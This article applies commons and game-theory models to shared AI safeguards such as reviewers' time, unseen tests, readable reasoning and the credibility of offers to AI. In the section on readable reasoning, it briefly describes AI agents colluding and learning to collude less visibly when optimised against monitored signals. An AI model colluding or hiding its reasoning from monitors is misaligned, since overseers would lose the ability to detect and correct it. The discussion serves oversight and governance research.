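# Collective overuse of shared AI safeguards by competing deployers

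## What a shared safeguard is and how overuse wears it down

In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program that moves data across the internet, stopped paying outsiders for reporting security flaws. Plausible but unfounded reports written with AI were taking up too much of their reviewers' time, as Baltes, Cheong and Treude recount in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026). The change also ended payments to people who reported real flaws.

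Collective overuse of shared AI safeguards is the general form of that problem. Many organisations running AI systems depend on the same protections against AI going wrong, such as skilled people who can check the systems' output, or tests the systems have not seen. Some profitable ways of using AI weaken those protections. An organisation that profits this way bears only part of the loss and its rivals bear the rest, so each has a reason to continue past the point where all of them would be better off stopping. People have long asked whether rivals can keep to a norm of restraint over pastures, fisheries and polluted rivers, and the same question now applies to AI safeguards.

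A *deployer* is an organisation that puts AI systems into use, including a developer that runs its own models. A *shared safeguard* is a protection against AI harm that several deployers rely on and that none of them owns alone. An *eroding use* is a use of an AI capability that benefits the deployer and weakens a shared safeguard. It need not be malicious or careless. For example, the invented curl reports had largely disappeared by October 2026, but accurate AI-assisted reports were still so numerous and so long that reading them was a burden. The *safeguard stock* is how much protection the safeguard still gives. Eroding use reduces the stock, and time or investment may rebuild it.

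A *restraint norm* is a shared expectation that deployers limit a use that erodes a shared safeguard, backed by the belief that others do so too. The norm requires this belief, so a company that sends few reports only because it has little to report is not following one. Its current behaviour doesn't reliably predict what it will do when it has more to report.

The curl case fits these terms imperfectly, since individuals can send bug reports as easily as organisations can. The mechanism is the same for both, but it may be easier to get a handful of large companies to agree on a limit than to get everyone on the internet to do so.

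### Underprovided or overused

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, and by whether people who don't pay can be kept out. It is hard to exclude people from either a *public good* or a *common-pool resource*. One person's use of a public good, such as a stable climate, doesn't reduce it for others, but each user of a common-pool resource, such as fish in the open ocean, leaves less for the rest. People supply too little of a public good because each can wait for others to pay for it, and they take too much from a common pool. More funding helps with undersupply but doesn't limit how much people take.

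Writers on AI safety have used both descriptions. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety signed a statement on the need "to recognize AI safety as a global public good" (reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives the economic argument for this description. A company pays for its own safety measures but the benefits spread to everyone, so markets may supply too little safety. Companies and countries can also free-ride by enjoying the safety that others have paid for.

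The paper's classification is less uniform than its title suggests. It treats the knowledge produced by safety research much like a public good, but not computing infrastructure, research money or specialised staff, because one user's share of these is unavailable to others and owners can exclude outsiders.

Other work also uses the language of the commons. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) treats adherence to AI ethics guidelines as a social dilemma in which everyone does best if all comply, but no one gains by complying alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes AI agents from different organisations that each pursue a sensible goal and together degrade a resource they all need. Baltes and colleagues identify the resource as reviewer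 capacity, the time and expertise available to assess contributions to software.

These descriptions are compatible because they apply to different parts of AI safety. A published method for testing models is a public good because a thousand companies can use it without degrading it. The time of the people who check the results is a common pool. A deployer can pay generously for the method and still use up the reviewers' time, and a policy that only raises spending on safety research would not address that overuse.

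### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The standard account of overuse is *The Tragedy of the Commons* by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), which describes a pasture that anyone may use. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain that Hardin puts at nearly +1. The extra grazing harms the pasture for everybody, so the herdsman bears only a fraction of −1. Because the gain exceeds his share of the harm, he adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, until the pasture fails. The pasture may last for centuries, however, while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small.

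Read literally, the two figures cancel out for the group, because one herdsman gains about 1 and the herdsmen together lose 1. The pasture is ruined only if an extra animal harms the group more than it benefits its owner, which becomes true as the pasture fills up. This is the condition to look for in any supposed AI commons, because a selfish use can still do more good than harm overall.

Hardin also applies the argument to pollution, where people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out. A polluter's share of the damage from untreated waste is smaller than the cost of treating it, so the polluter dumps it in the river. Most uses of AI that wear down a shared safeguard resemble pollution more than grazing. A company that swamps reviewers with machine-written reports uses up their attention as a by-product of pursuing something else. Pollution also needs a different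 remedy, because owners can divide a pasture but nobody can readily fence air or flowing water. Hardin turns instead to laws and taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it.

Hardin argues that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. When bison were plentiful, a plainsman who killed one only for its tongue was not being wasteful in any important sense, but the same act would appal people once only a few thousand remained. By the same logic, a machine-written report does little harm to a team with idle reviewers but a good deal to a team with a year's backlog. A fixed rule of conduct therefore fits badly, because the right limit depends on how much of the shared resource is left. Hardin also puts little faith in appeals to responsibility. He argues that voluntary taxes would favour people without a conscience, and he recommends "mutual coercion,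 mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known reply. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the economics award she shared credits her with evidence on how associations of users govern common pools through rules and enforcement. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) contrasts her work with Hardin's. Hardin's pasture is an *open-access* resource, which means anyone may enter and no rule limits what they take. Real shared pastures have rarely worked that way. A known group of users held them, decided who could graze and how much, and punished those who took more. Irrigation districts, inshore fisheries and alpine pastures run this way have lasted for centuries.

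Ostrom found that government, private and community property have each succeeded in some places and failed in others. The firmer finding is that people tend to overuse valuable resources under open access.

For AI, much depends on whether deployers can become a known group with its own rules. The curl reporters could not, because anyone the project banned could open a new account the next day, as the Linux news site LWN noted. The companies that build the most capable models are closer to Ostrom's fishing villages, since they are few and know who the others are, but far more businesses build on their models.

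Reid and colleagues doubt that goodwill is enough, even inside a known group. They argue that an organisation that instructs its agents to use a shared resource sparingly soon loses out to counterparties that do not, so a common framework has to enforce the limits. This is a plausible inference from competitive pressure. It is a reason to doubt unenforced restraint but not self-government, and Reid and colleagues themselves cite Ostrom's conditions as the design space for their controls.

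### Four tests of fit

A safeguard can matter a great deal and still not be a commons. Four tests help to decide.

Several deployers must rely on the safeguard, since a protection that serves one company is that company's own responsibility. Each use must weaken it; otherwise it is a public good, which nobody can overuse. It must also recover slowly. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that uses up its shared daily allowance of credits for a software service long before the reset, stalling all the agents' work. This example doesn't meet the condition, because the allowance is full again by the next day. Finally, users must be hard to exclude, because an owner who can turn people away can also ration access or charge for it.

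| Safeguard | Several deployers rely on it | Each use weakens it | It recovers slowly | Users are hard to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | Yes in open projects; weak for a company's own staff | Yes | Partly: hours return daily, skill and goodwill slowly | Yes in open projects |
| Unseen tests | Yes | Weak: only uses that expose the test or train on it | Yes: someone must write a new test | Weak where a keeper holds the test privately |
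| Readable reasoning | Weak: each developer trains its own models | Weak: some training may do it, ordinary running need not | Unclear | Weak: the developer controls the training |
| Credibility of what humans tell AI systems | Plausible | Plausible, but an argument more than a measurement | Plausible | Mostly, though companies could fence off a part |

Reviewers' time fits the model most closely. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review capacity that has a ceiling and grows slowly, while anyone can become a submitter and submitters can easily increase their output. If the volume stays above capacity, people go on approving material they no longer scrutinise. Rules such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, assume that reviewers can still do the work.

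Recovery is the weak spot in this row. Reviewers have new hours each day, but the supply of competent reviewers takes years to recover, since junior developers learn the skill partly by reviewing alongside experienced ones. Willingness to review can also run out. Baltes and colleagues argue that AI reviewers don't remove the limit as long as a human must check any part of a contribution, because total review time still rises with the number of contributions, while producing them still takes little effort.

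Copying is a danger to tests whose value depends on models not having seen them. Once the questions have entered a model's training, a good score no longer shows that the model can handle a new problem. Garrido-Merchán gives a different reason for counting evaluation benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, among the resources with the features of a commons. He argues that curating and hosting them takes scarce labour, even though copying a dataset does not diminish it. The loss of unseen questions is a better reason for putting tests in the table, but it covers fewer uses, because a developer can run a model on a test without training on the answers.

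Readable reasoning is the weakest example of a shared safeguard. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that comes before the answer, and *monitorability* is how well a reader of that text can tell what the model is doing and why. Reid and colleagues recommend reviewing such text for signs that agents are colluding. When agents discuss collusion openly in their messages, they warn against optimising the agents against the signal that overseers watch, since this would encourage them to collude less visibly. The warning extends naturally to chains of thought, and it shows how using the safeguard could wear it down. It does not show that the safeguard is shared, because one developer's training may leave every other developer's models as readable as before.

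The last row needs explaining. Developers routinely test models in invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that if models come to expect an endless variety of these, they could find every situation they meet less credible. If a company then makes a model a real offer, such as payment for evidence that the model's goals differ from those its makers intended, the model may mistake the offer for another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* raises the same doubt about offers. It also observes that models may learn of a company's honesty policy from public discussion in their training data. Models could learn of deception the same way, and then one company's tests would damage another company's credibility.

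Redwood Research's proposals concern what an AI company should do about its own honesty, so calling this credibility a commons goes a step beyond them. The proposals are most informative about the exclusion test. A company can forbid its employees to fake certain offers, but it can hardly stop outside users from lying to its models, especially users who can retrain them. One proposal is an "honesty string", a fixed phrase that the company uses only when it is telling the truth and filters out of ordinary users' input. If the string worked, it would exclude ordinary users from part of the commons.

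### Five deployers and one decision

A small example shows why restraint is hard even when everybody understands the problem. Five deployers share a safeguard, and each decides once, without knowing what the others will do, whether to use it in a way that erodes it. Doing so adds 3 to that deployer's result and subtracts 1 from every deployer's result, including its own. The table gives the result for any one deployer.

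| Other deployers that overuse | Result if this one holds back | Result if this one overuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

A deployer that overuses alone gains 3, bears 1 of the damage and comes out 2 ahead. The same advantage of 2 appears in every row, so a deployer does better by overusing whatever the others do, even if it is certain that they will show restraint. If all five follow this reasoning, each gains 3, bears 5 and ends with −2, whereas each would have ended with 0 if all had shown restraint.

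Let *b* be the gain to the deployer that overuses the safeguard, *c* the resulting loss to each deployer, and *n* the number of deployers. Each deployer is tempted to overuse the safeguard when *b* is greater than *c*, and overuse harms the group when *b* is less than *n* times *c*. Both conditions hold here, since *b* is 3, *c* is 1 and *n* times *c* is 5. If every deployer overused the safeguard, two deployers would each gain 1, three would break even, and four or more would each lose. The use is the same in each case, but more deployers depend on what it damages, which is a numerical example of Hardin's point about the state of the system.

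Competition adds to the temptation. A deployer that overuses the safeguard always finishes 3 ahead of any deployer that held back in the same period, and companies competing for the same customers may care more about that lead than about their absolute result.

A *sanction* is a penalty that others impose on a deployer for breaking a norm. With these numbers, a sanction larger than 2 would make restraint the better choice if every breach were detected. *Observability* is how well deployers or outsiders can see what a deployer does. If they catch only one breach in four, the sanction has to exceed 8 to have the same average effect. Alternatively, one deployer may have so much at stake that it holds back out of self-interest, as it would if each of its own uses caused it a loss of more than 3. Blomquist and colleagues discuss a similar possibility for powerful states, which may supply a public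 good out of self-interest whatever others contribute. This helps less in a common pool, because the large deployer's restraint does not stop the other four.

The example leaves out time. If the five deployers face the same choice repeatedly, the others may respond to one deployer's overuse in ways that later hurt that deployer. The example also treats damage as a one-time loss, whereas damage to a real safeguard may persist.

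### What it means for the norm to survive

The safeguard stock at the start of the next period equals the current stock, plus what recovers, minus what is lost to eroding use. A restraint norm *survives* if the deployers' combined use stays below the safeguard's recovery rate, even when new deployers arrive and when a deployer could gain a lot by breaking the norm.

Suppose a group of reviewers can properly check 100 reports a week, and five deployers each limit themselves to 18. The total is 90, so the reviewers keep up. If a sixth deployer joins and respects the same limit, the total rises to 108 and the backlog grows by eight reports every week, although nobody has broken a rule. The shared limit still works only if all six cut back to 16. Even without a newcomer, the reviewers fall behind if one of the original five gives in to temptation and submits 30 reports instead of 18, which brings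 the total to 102.

This standard is stricter than compliance with a limit, since deployers can comply with a limit that is too generous. The recovery rate can also fall along with the stock. If experienced reviewers leave, fewer people remain to train new ones, and a previously sustainable volume of reports becomes unsustainable.

Existing models of AI rivalry cover parts of this problem. LaCroix and Mohseni study adherence to ethics guidelines and find that coordination is more likely in smaller groups where cooperating requires little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms racing to build more capable AI at the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is past a safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of alignment research. Racing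 remains a possible outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as development can. But the threshold moves at a fixed rate that neither firm can alter, so firms in this model can outrun the protection but can't wear it down.

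## When far-sighted rivals keep to restraint in game theory

The five deployers in the example above choose only once, so none of them has to consider how the others will react. Most real deployers interact repeatedly. A company that swamps a team of reviewers this quarter will want their time next quarter too, and by then its rivals may have stopped holding back. For half a century, game theorists have studied when the prospect of such a reaction is enough to keep selfish players to a deal.

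### A threat of future overuse

Suppose the five deployers face the same choice in every period, without end. Overuse still adds 3 to a deployer's own result and subtracts 1 from all five results. Each deployer follows a *trigger strategy*: it holds back until someone overuses the safeguard, then overuses it in every later period. While all five hold back, each gets 0 per period. The first deployer to overuse the safeguard gets 2 in that period and −2 in every later one, because all five then overuse it.

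Whether that trade benefits the deployer depends on the *discount factor*, a number *d* between 0 and 1 that measures how much the deployer values the next period compared with this one. A loss of 2 in the next period counts as 2*d* today, a loss of 2 in the period after that counts as 2*d*², and the endless series adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The deployer gains nothing overall by breaking the norm if this sum is at least 2, which is true when *d* is at least 0.5.

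The same steps work for other numbers. With a gain of *b* from overuse and a loss of *c* to each of *n* deployers, breaking the norm brings in *b* − *c* once, and the collapse then costs *nc* − *b* in every later period. Restraint holds if

*b* − *c* ≤ (*nc* − *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*), or, rearranged, *d* ≥ (*b* − *c*)/((*n* − 1)*c*).

The threat is believable because once the others overuse the safeguard, a deployer does best to overuse it as well. Game theorists call such a set of plans a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own plan.

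A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a yearly discount factor of 0.91, which easily meets the requirement of 0.5. But *d* also has to include the chance that there is no next round, because the company fails or because the technology changes so much that nobody cares about old breaches. If the company puts this chance at 50% a year, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.45, and the threat no longer deters it. For AI companies, the chance of no next round is probably a bigger obstacle to restraint than ordinary impatience.

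### What makes restraint harder to sustain

The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| None: others notice overuse after one period | 0.50 |
| Others notice after four periods | 0.84 |
| Others notice after twelve periods | 0.94 |
| Fifty deployers, same total damage from each overuse | 0.59 |
| A false alarm in one period out of ten | 0.56 |
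| Punishment lasts two periods, then restraint resumes | 0.62 |
| A head start worth 16 to a deployer that overuses alone | 0.90 |
| Everyone knows which period is the last | No value is enough |

If nobody notices the overuse for *k* periods, the deployer collects its gain in all of them before the punishment starts. Restraint then holds only if *d* to the power *k* is at least the earlier threshold of 0.5, so a lag of four periods raises the required *d* to the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. For example, a company that sees a 40% chance each year that the game ends has an effective yearly discount factor of 0.55. It holds back if its rivals would find out within a year, but overuses the safeguard if they would need two years, because 0.55 squared is only 0.30. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, where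 two firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace if they can hide their capabilities.

Adding deployers need not make restraint much harder to sustain. If each overuse does total damage of 5 however many deployers share it, each of fifty deployers bears only 0.1 and has more to gain from breaking the norm. Yet the requirement never rises above 0.6, because every deployer still loses 2 per period after the collapse. If each newcomer instead suffers a full loss of 1, the requirement falls, since overuse now does more total damage. Observability may be a bigger problem in large groups, because it is harder to tell which of fifty companies broke the norm than which of five.

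False alarms barely change the discount factor that the deployers need, but they can greatly reduce how long the norm lasts. If the deployers wrongly conclude in one period out of ten that somebody has overused the safeguard, and each false alarm ends restraint for good, the norm has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 periods even if nobody breaks it. The deployers can reduce this risk by punishing for a few periods and then returning to restraint. Three periods of punishment require a discount factor of 0.54, and two require 0.62. One period is never enough, because the loss from the punishment is no larger than the gain from the breach and comes later.

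Restraint suffers most when deployers know which period is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that period, so everyone overuses the safeguard. Deployers can foresee this, so their behaviour in the second-to-last period has no effect on what follows, and everyone overuses the safeguard then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, describe this *backward induction* as the reason cooperation fails in the finite game. An unknown end date does less damage because it only lowers *d*.

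A prize for finishing first also raises the requirement, but by less and less as the prize grows. In the example, a prize of 16 raises it from 0.50 to 0.90, and doubling the prize to 32 raises it only to about 0.94. Some prizes also leave rivals no later period in which to punish the winner. If one breach wins a company the whole market, for example, the company will hold back only if restraint earns it enough in every period to outweigh the prize.

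### Safeguards that run down

So far each period has started afresh. A real safeguard carries its damage forward, which makes overuse a bad way to punish overuse.

The reviewers in the earlier example can check 100 reports a week, and five deployers send 18 each. If one of them goes up to 30, the backlog grows by 2 reports a week. If the other four retaliate by doing the same, it grows by 50 a week, 25 times as fast, which also hurts everyone else who needs the reviewers. After ten weeks of retaliation, 500 reports are waiting, and once all five deployers return to 18, the reviewers need 50 weeks to catch up. All five would therefore do better to forgive a breach and start again, but a deployer that expects forgiveness has less reason to hold back.

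Users of a shared stock can still sustain restraint. As Salizzoni and colleagues recount, Polasky and co-authors showed in 2006 that users of a renewable resource such as a fishery can keep it at its best level if they are patient enough and few enough for the rate at which it grows back. They punish an offender by forcing it to keep harvesting when the stock is so low that harvesting loses money, until the offence has cost the offender everything it could have earned later. This punishment works because the fish return, so deployers could hardly use it to protect a safeguard that takes years to rebuild.

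Deployers also have little reason to save a safeguard that is nearly used up. Suppose the loss from each overuse shrinks in proportion to what is left, while the gain stays at 3. With 80% of the stock left, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.69. At 60% it reaches 1, and no amount of patience sustains restraint. At that point the five deployers together no longer lose by overusing what remains, although the public may still lose a great deal.

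Hardin's pasture works the opposite way, with overuse doing more harm as the pasture fills up. A safeguard may follow both patterns, with each extra report doing more harm as reviewers become overloaded, then almost none once they have stopped reading. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar turning point. When its two firms are level with each other, both pause if they are only a little past the safety threshold, but both race beyond a certain distance. In that model, each further step adds no more danger than the one before it. If shared safeguards work like this, deployers who wait until the damage is obvious may miss the period when a norm of restraint is easiest to keep.

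### What the folk theorem allows

The general result behind these calculations is the *folk theorem*, which applies to games that repeat without end. Each player has a minimum average payoff, the lowest that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. If the players are patient enough, any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player at least their minimum can last as a Nash equilibrium.

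In the five-deployer game, the others can hold a deployer down to −2. Restraint by all five gives each of them 0, so the theorem covers it. The theorem also covers an arrangement in which all five overuse the safeguard every second period and average about −1, and one in which a single deployer always overuses it and gets 2 while the other four hold back and get −1 each. If the discount factor is at least two thirds, the four do better to tolerate this than to break the arrangement and trigger overuse by everyone. Overuse by everyone in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the deployers are.

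The theorem shows that restraint is possible among selfish deployers, but gives no reason to expect it. The equilibrium a group reaches depends on what its members believe about each other, and the theorem doesn't explain where those beliefs come from.

### The argument that repetition cannot rescue AI governance

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives the most formal version of the pessimistic case. He lists five conditions: several actors decide independently; each chooses between restraint and an advance that harms the others; each does better by advancing, whatever the others do; everyone would prefer universal restraint to universal advance; and enforcement faces serious obstacles. He concludes that when all five hold, everyone advances, and only radical structural change can alter that. He argues that the folk theorem doesn't apply because it requires perfect observation,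 enough patience and endless repetition. In AI, he points out, companies can train models in secret and copy them instantly.

The first four conditions describe the one-period game, where the result is not in dispute. The argument about repetition depends entirely on the fifth condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the same proof, Dasdan grants that the folk theorem applies if others can reliably detect a breach. Whether restraint can last is then an empirical question that depends on how soon deployers find out what their rivals are doing and how much they care about the future. The requirements are also looser than he suggests. If the deployers are patient enough, restraint can survive a long delay in observation or an occasional false alarm, and the game can eventually end as long as they don't know when.

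Dasdan's evidence on secrecy concerns the development of AI that matches or exceeds human general intelligence. Some uses that erode shared safeguards are much easier to see, since reviewers can count the reports they receive. A company's methods for training its own models are closer to the case he discusses.

His third condition is also open to challenge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, is the best move whatever rivals do. It argues that the gains from racing may be smaller than supporters believe, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Dasdan says what would refute him, including a voluntary, verifiable pause in AI development that lasts at least twelve months and includes major developers.

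### Races with a prize

Much recent work on AI competition models a contest in which timing decides who wins, rather than repeated dealings. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or wait one period. Releasing the product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm is liable if it causes harm. A firm that waits can run an internal test, which catches some share of unsafe products. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows. The two products' risks are correlated, because AI products increasingly build on the same few models.

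A numerical example shows how the race starts. Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period across the whole market, an unsafe one costs 1, both periods count equally, and the first mover keeps 80% of the market. Suppose also that the internal test is perfect, so firms learn nothing from an early release that they wouldn't learn by waiting, and that the products are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe.

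If the products have a 55% chance of being unsafe, an early release loses 0.10 on average in the first period. The extra market share is worth 0.135, so each firm releases early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. At 58%, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute the early releases in this range to fear of missing out. At 62%, both wait. Similar products make the race more likely. If the two products' risks were unrelated, the 55% case would also have an equilibrium in which both firms wait, because a firm would face a safe rival less often and its head start would be worth less.

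Firms in the model can also release early less often than would be best for them jointly. When internal tests are poor, each firm has a reason to let its rival try the technology on the public first and learn from the result. Sometimes the firms' combined profit would be highest if both released at once, but only one does, or neither. A company that holds back may therefore be waiting to learn from a rival's release, so its caution is not evidence of a restraint norm.

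*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to have negative value for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win. Each of the five deployers reasons the same way about the damage the other four do, which it suffers in any case.

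In the Chicago model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. In the one-period five-deployer game, a promise by one deployer does not change the others' best choice, because overuse is worth 2 more than restraint whatever the others do. Real deployers could be in either position. If they overuse safeguards partly because they fear falling behind, one company's restraint may ease the pressure on the rest.

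Whether greater danger slows a race depends on the model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it doesn't. As the damage from a catastrophe grows, firms deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions. This may be partly arithmetic, since greater damage makes more deployments unprofitable, and a winner-takes-all race gives firms a reason to deploy anyway. But according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, high risk rules out perpetual racing in the Fudenberg and Koh model. The results probably differ because the loser of a winner-takes-all race has little to protect, whereas a firm that earns steady profits without winning could lose them in a disaster.

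Most uses that erode shared safeguards are part of routine business, and companies that send machine-written work to reviewers expect to be doing so next year. A repeated game therefore describes their situation better than a race does. But a developer that believes AGI is close may treat the present as the last period of the game, in which case no threat of future punishment will deter it.

### Liability and safety rules

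Outside rules can change the payoffs directly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) explains why companies may check AI systems' work too little. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. As the gap widens, deploying systems with unverified output becomes profitable, because the deployer keeps the gains and spreads the risk. Suppose a check costs 4 and prevents an expected harm of 10. A deployer that bears 30% of the harm saves only 3 by checking, so it skips the check, even though checking would leave society better off by 6. The deployer would check if it were liable for more than 40% of the harm.

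The model by Catalini and colleagues comes closer to having a safeguard stock than the other economic models here. In it, people build expertise through routine work, so a company that automates its entry-level jobs also reduces the future supply of people who can check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to verify AI as a shortcut, since both may have the same blind spots. They recommend that governments treat verification infrastructure as a public good and make companies liable for rare, severe harms. Liability would give deployers a reason to check more, but it would also increase demand for the same reviewers, so it works better alongside investment in people who can do the checking.

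Full liability can make a firm too cautious. In the model of Choi and colleagues, this happens because the firm pays for all the harm from its product but keeps only part of the benefit. If consumers gain 2 for every 1 the firm earns, the best liability is one third of the harm. Even then, liability corrects only what the two firms would choose together, and each still has a reason to move first. Choi and colleagues therefore also propose reducing the first-mover advantage, for example through public support for open models, and regulating risky releases directly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the related conclusion that, in its model of a race, private liability raises the cost of unsafe deployment and sharing the prize makes deploying first less attractive.

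A badly placed rule can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. Both invest in safety and share the revenue, and the developer moves first. If a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist's finished product, at or below the level the two would have reached anyway, the developer invests less because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The product ends up less safe than it would be without the rule. This can also happen when weak rules cover both companies, but not when a rule covers only the developer.

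Well-chosen minimums for both companies can make the product safer and both companies better off. Without such rules, each holds back some investment because it expects to benefit from the other's. The rules let the developer invest more without worrying that the specialist will do less. Laufer and colleagues describe them as a *commitment device*, which lets the companies make promises they couldn't otherwise keep. Their model covers investment in one product's safety, so it is of little use for predicting how fast a shared safeguard wears out. But it suggests that a limit on the companies at the end of the chain can reduce the effort of those at the start.

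### Refundable deposits

Deposits are another way to make promises credible, and they are relevant to Dasdan's claim that repetition doesn't help when the game must end. In the scheme that Salizzoni and colleagues propose, players act in each period, see what everyone did, and then decide whether to pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary. When the game ends, the intermediary returns the deposits to everyone except the first player to break the agreement. No money passes between players.

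For the five deployers, restraint is hardest to sustain in the last period, when overuse brings in 2 and nobody can retaliate. If each of them has at least 2 on deposit by then, overuse is no longer profitable. The prospect of restraint in the last period gives them a reason for restraint in the period before it, so backward induction no longer rules out cooperation in the finite game. The players can build up the deposit cheaply. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a payment of 0.1 per period, each deployer's payments have a present value of at most 1, however long the game lasts, while the sum on deposit reaches 2 after 20 periods and 10 after 100. In a two-player version of the dilemma, the scheme could sustain cooperation in games as short as two or three periods for most of the payoffs that Salizzoni and colleagues took from earlier research.

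However, deposits work in that two-player game only if the players care enough about the future to cooperate in an endless game. For the five deployers, this corresponds to the same discount factor of 0.5 as before.

The deposit scheme could also spare the safeguard, because the offender loses money and the others need not retaliate with overuse. Salizzoni and colleagues test this in a game where eight players contribute to a public good for ten periods. After a breach, some of the players keep contributing because their own deposits give them a reason to. The deposit must be larger, though, since the offender still benefits from what the others contribute. In their extension to a commons with a changing stock, however, the players go back to harvesting without regard for the future after a breach, so the threat still includes the ruin of the resource. The extension is also a sketch that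 builds on the fishery model of Polasky and co-authors, and the general result for games with a changing stock is a conjecture.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a different use of an intermediary, which would arrange deals between AI companies to share computing power and data. It would charge a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress, and companies that cheat would lose access to future deals. Like a deposit, exclusion punishes the offender without damaging a safeguard. But exclusion deters only companies that expect many more profitable deals, so it is weakest near the end of a race, when a deposit is most useful.

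Deposits therefore answer part of Dasdan's argument, because they can sustain restraint despite a known end and make promises credible between rivals who don't trust each other. But the rivals still have to trust an intermediary to follow its refund rule, and the intermediary has to know who broke the agreement first. Salizzoni and colleagues assume that everyone sees every action, and they leave unreliable evidence to later research.

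## When restraint spreads or dies out by imitation

A deployer that follows a trigger strategy has to judge how soon its rivals will notice a breach, how they will respond and how long the game will last. Few companies can know these things. It is easier to see which competitors are growing and copy them. Competition can also spread a practice without any copying, because companies that earn more expand while others shrink or close. Either way, a practice spreads because it has been profitable so far, even if it is ruining a safeguard that everyone will need later.

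*Evolutionary game theory* studies how behavior spreads or dies out by imitation. It began in biology, where successful animals leave more offspring, but its equations can also describe companies that copy successful competitors. The models below assume that deployers behave this way, but none includes data on companies to test the assumption. They are therefore more useful for understanding what helps or hurts restraint than for predicting what a particular company will do.

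### How a practice spreads

Let *x* be the share of deployers that hold back. The standard equation for how this share changes over time is called *replicator dynamics*:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff from restraint − payoff from overuse)

Restraint spreads when it has a higher payoff than overuse, and it spreads faster when the difference is larger. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is zero when all deployers do the same thing, because nobody has a different behavior to copy. According to *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022), the equation follows from an imitation rule in which switching is proportional to the difference in payoffs.

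Suppose a large population of deployers plays the earlier one-decision game in random groups of five. Overuse always gives a deployer a result 2 higher than restraint does, so the share of deployers holding back, *x*, changes at the rate −2*x*(1 − *x*). If 90% hold back at the start, 55% still do after one unit of time and 14% after two. As restraint declines, the average result falls from −0.2 towards −2. But deployers that overuse the safeguard always do better than the others, so copying successful deployers never leads back to restraint.

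A population is *evolutionarily stable* if it returns to its old state after a few members try something else. In this game, universal overuse is stable and universal restraint is not, because a single deployer that starts overusing the safeguards does better and attracts imitators.

### When the stock changes what pays

The result can change if overuse becomes less attractive as the safeguard wears down. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) models a population whose behaviour changes a resource, which in turn changes the payoffs. The model is about commons in general and applies readily to safeguards.

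Deployers meet in pairs. When the safeguard is intact, a deployer that holds back gets 3 if the other one does too and 0 if the other overuses it, while overuse brings 5 and 1 in the same two situations. When the safeguard is exhausted, the payoffs swap places and restraint pays more. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average. If *S* is the safeguard stock, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (intact), the two equations are:

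ε × d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)(1 − 2*S*)

d*S*/d*t* = *S*(1 − *S*)(θ*x* − (1 − *x*))

The number θ is how fast restrained deployers restore the stock relative to how fast the others deplete it. The number ε sets the pace of imitation. When ε is small, deployers change their behaviour quickly compared with how fast the stock changes.

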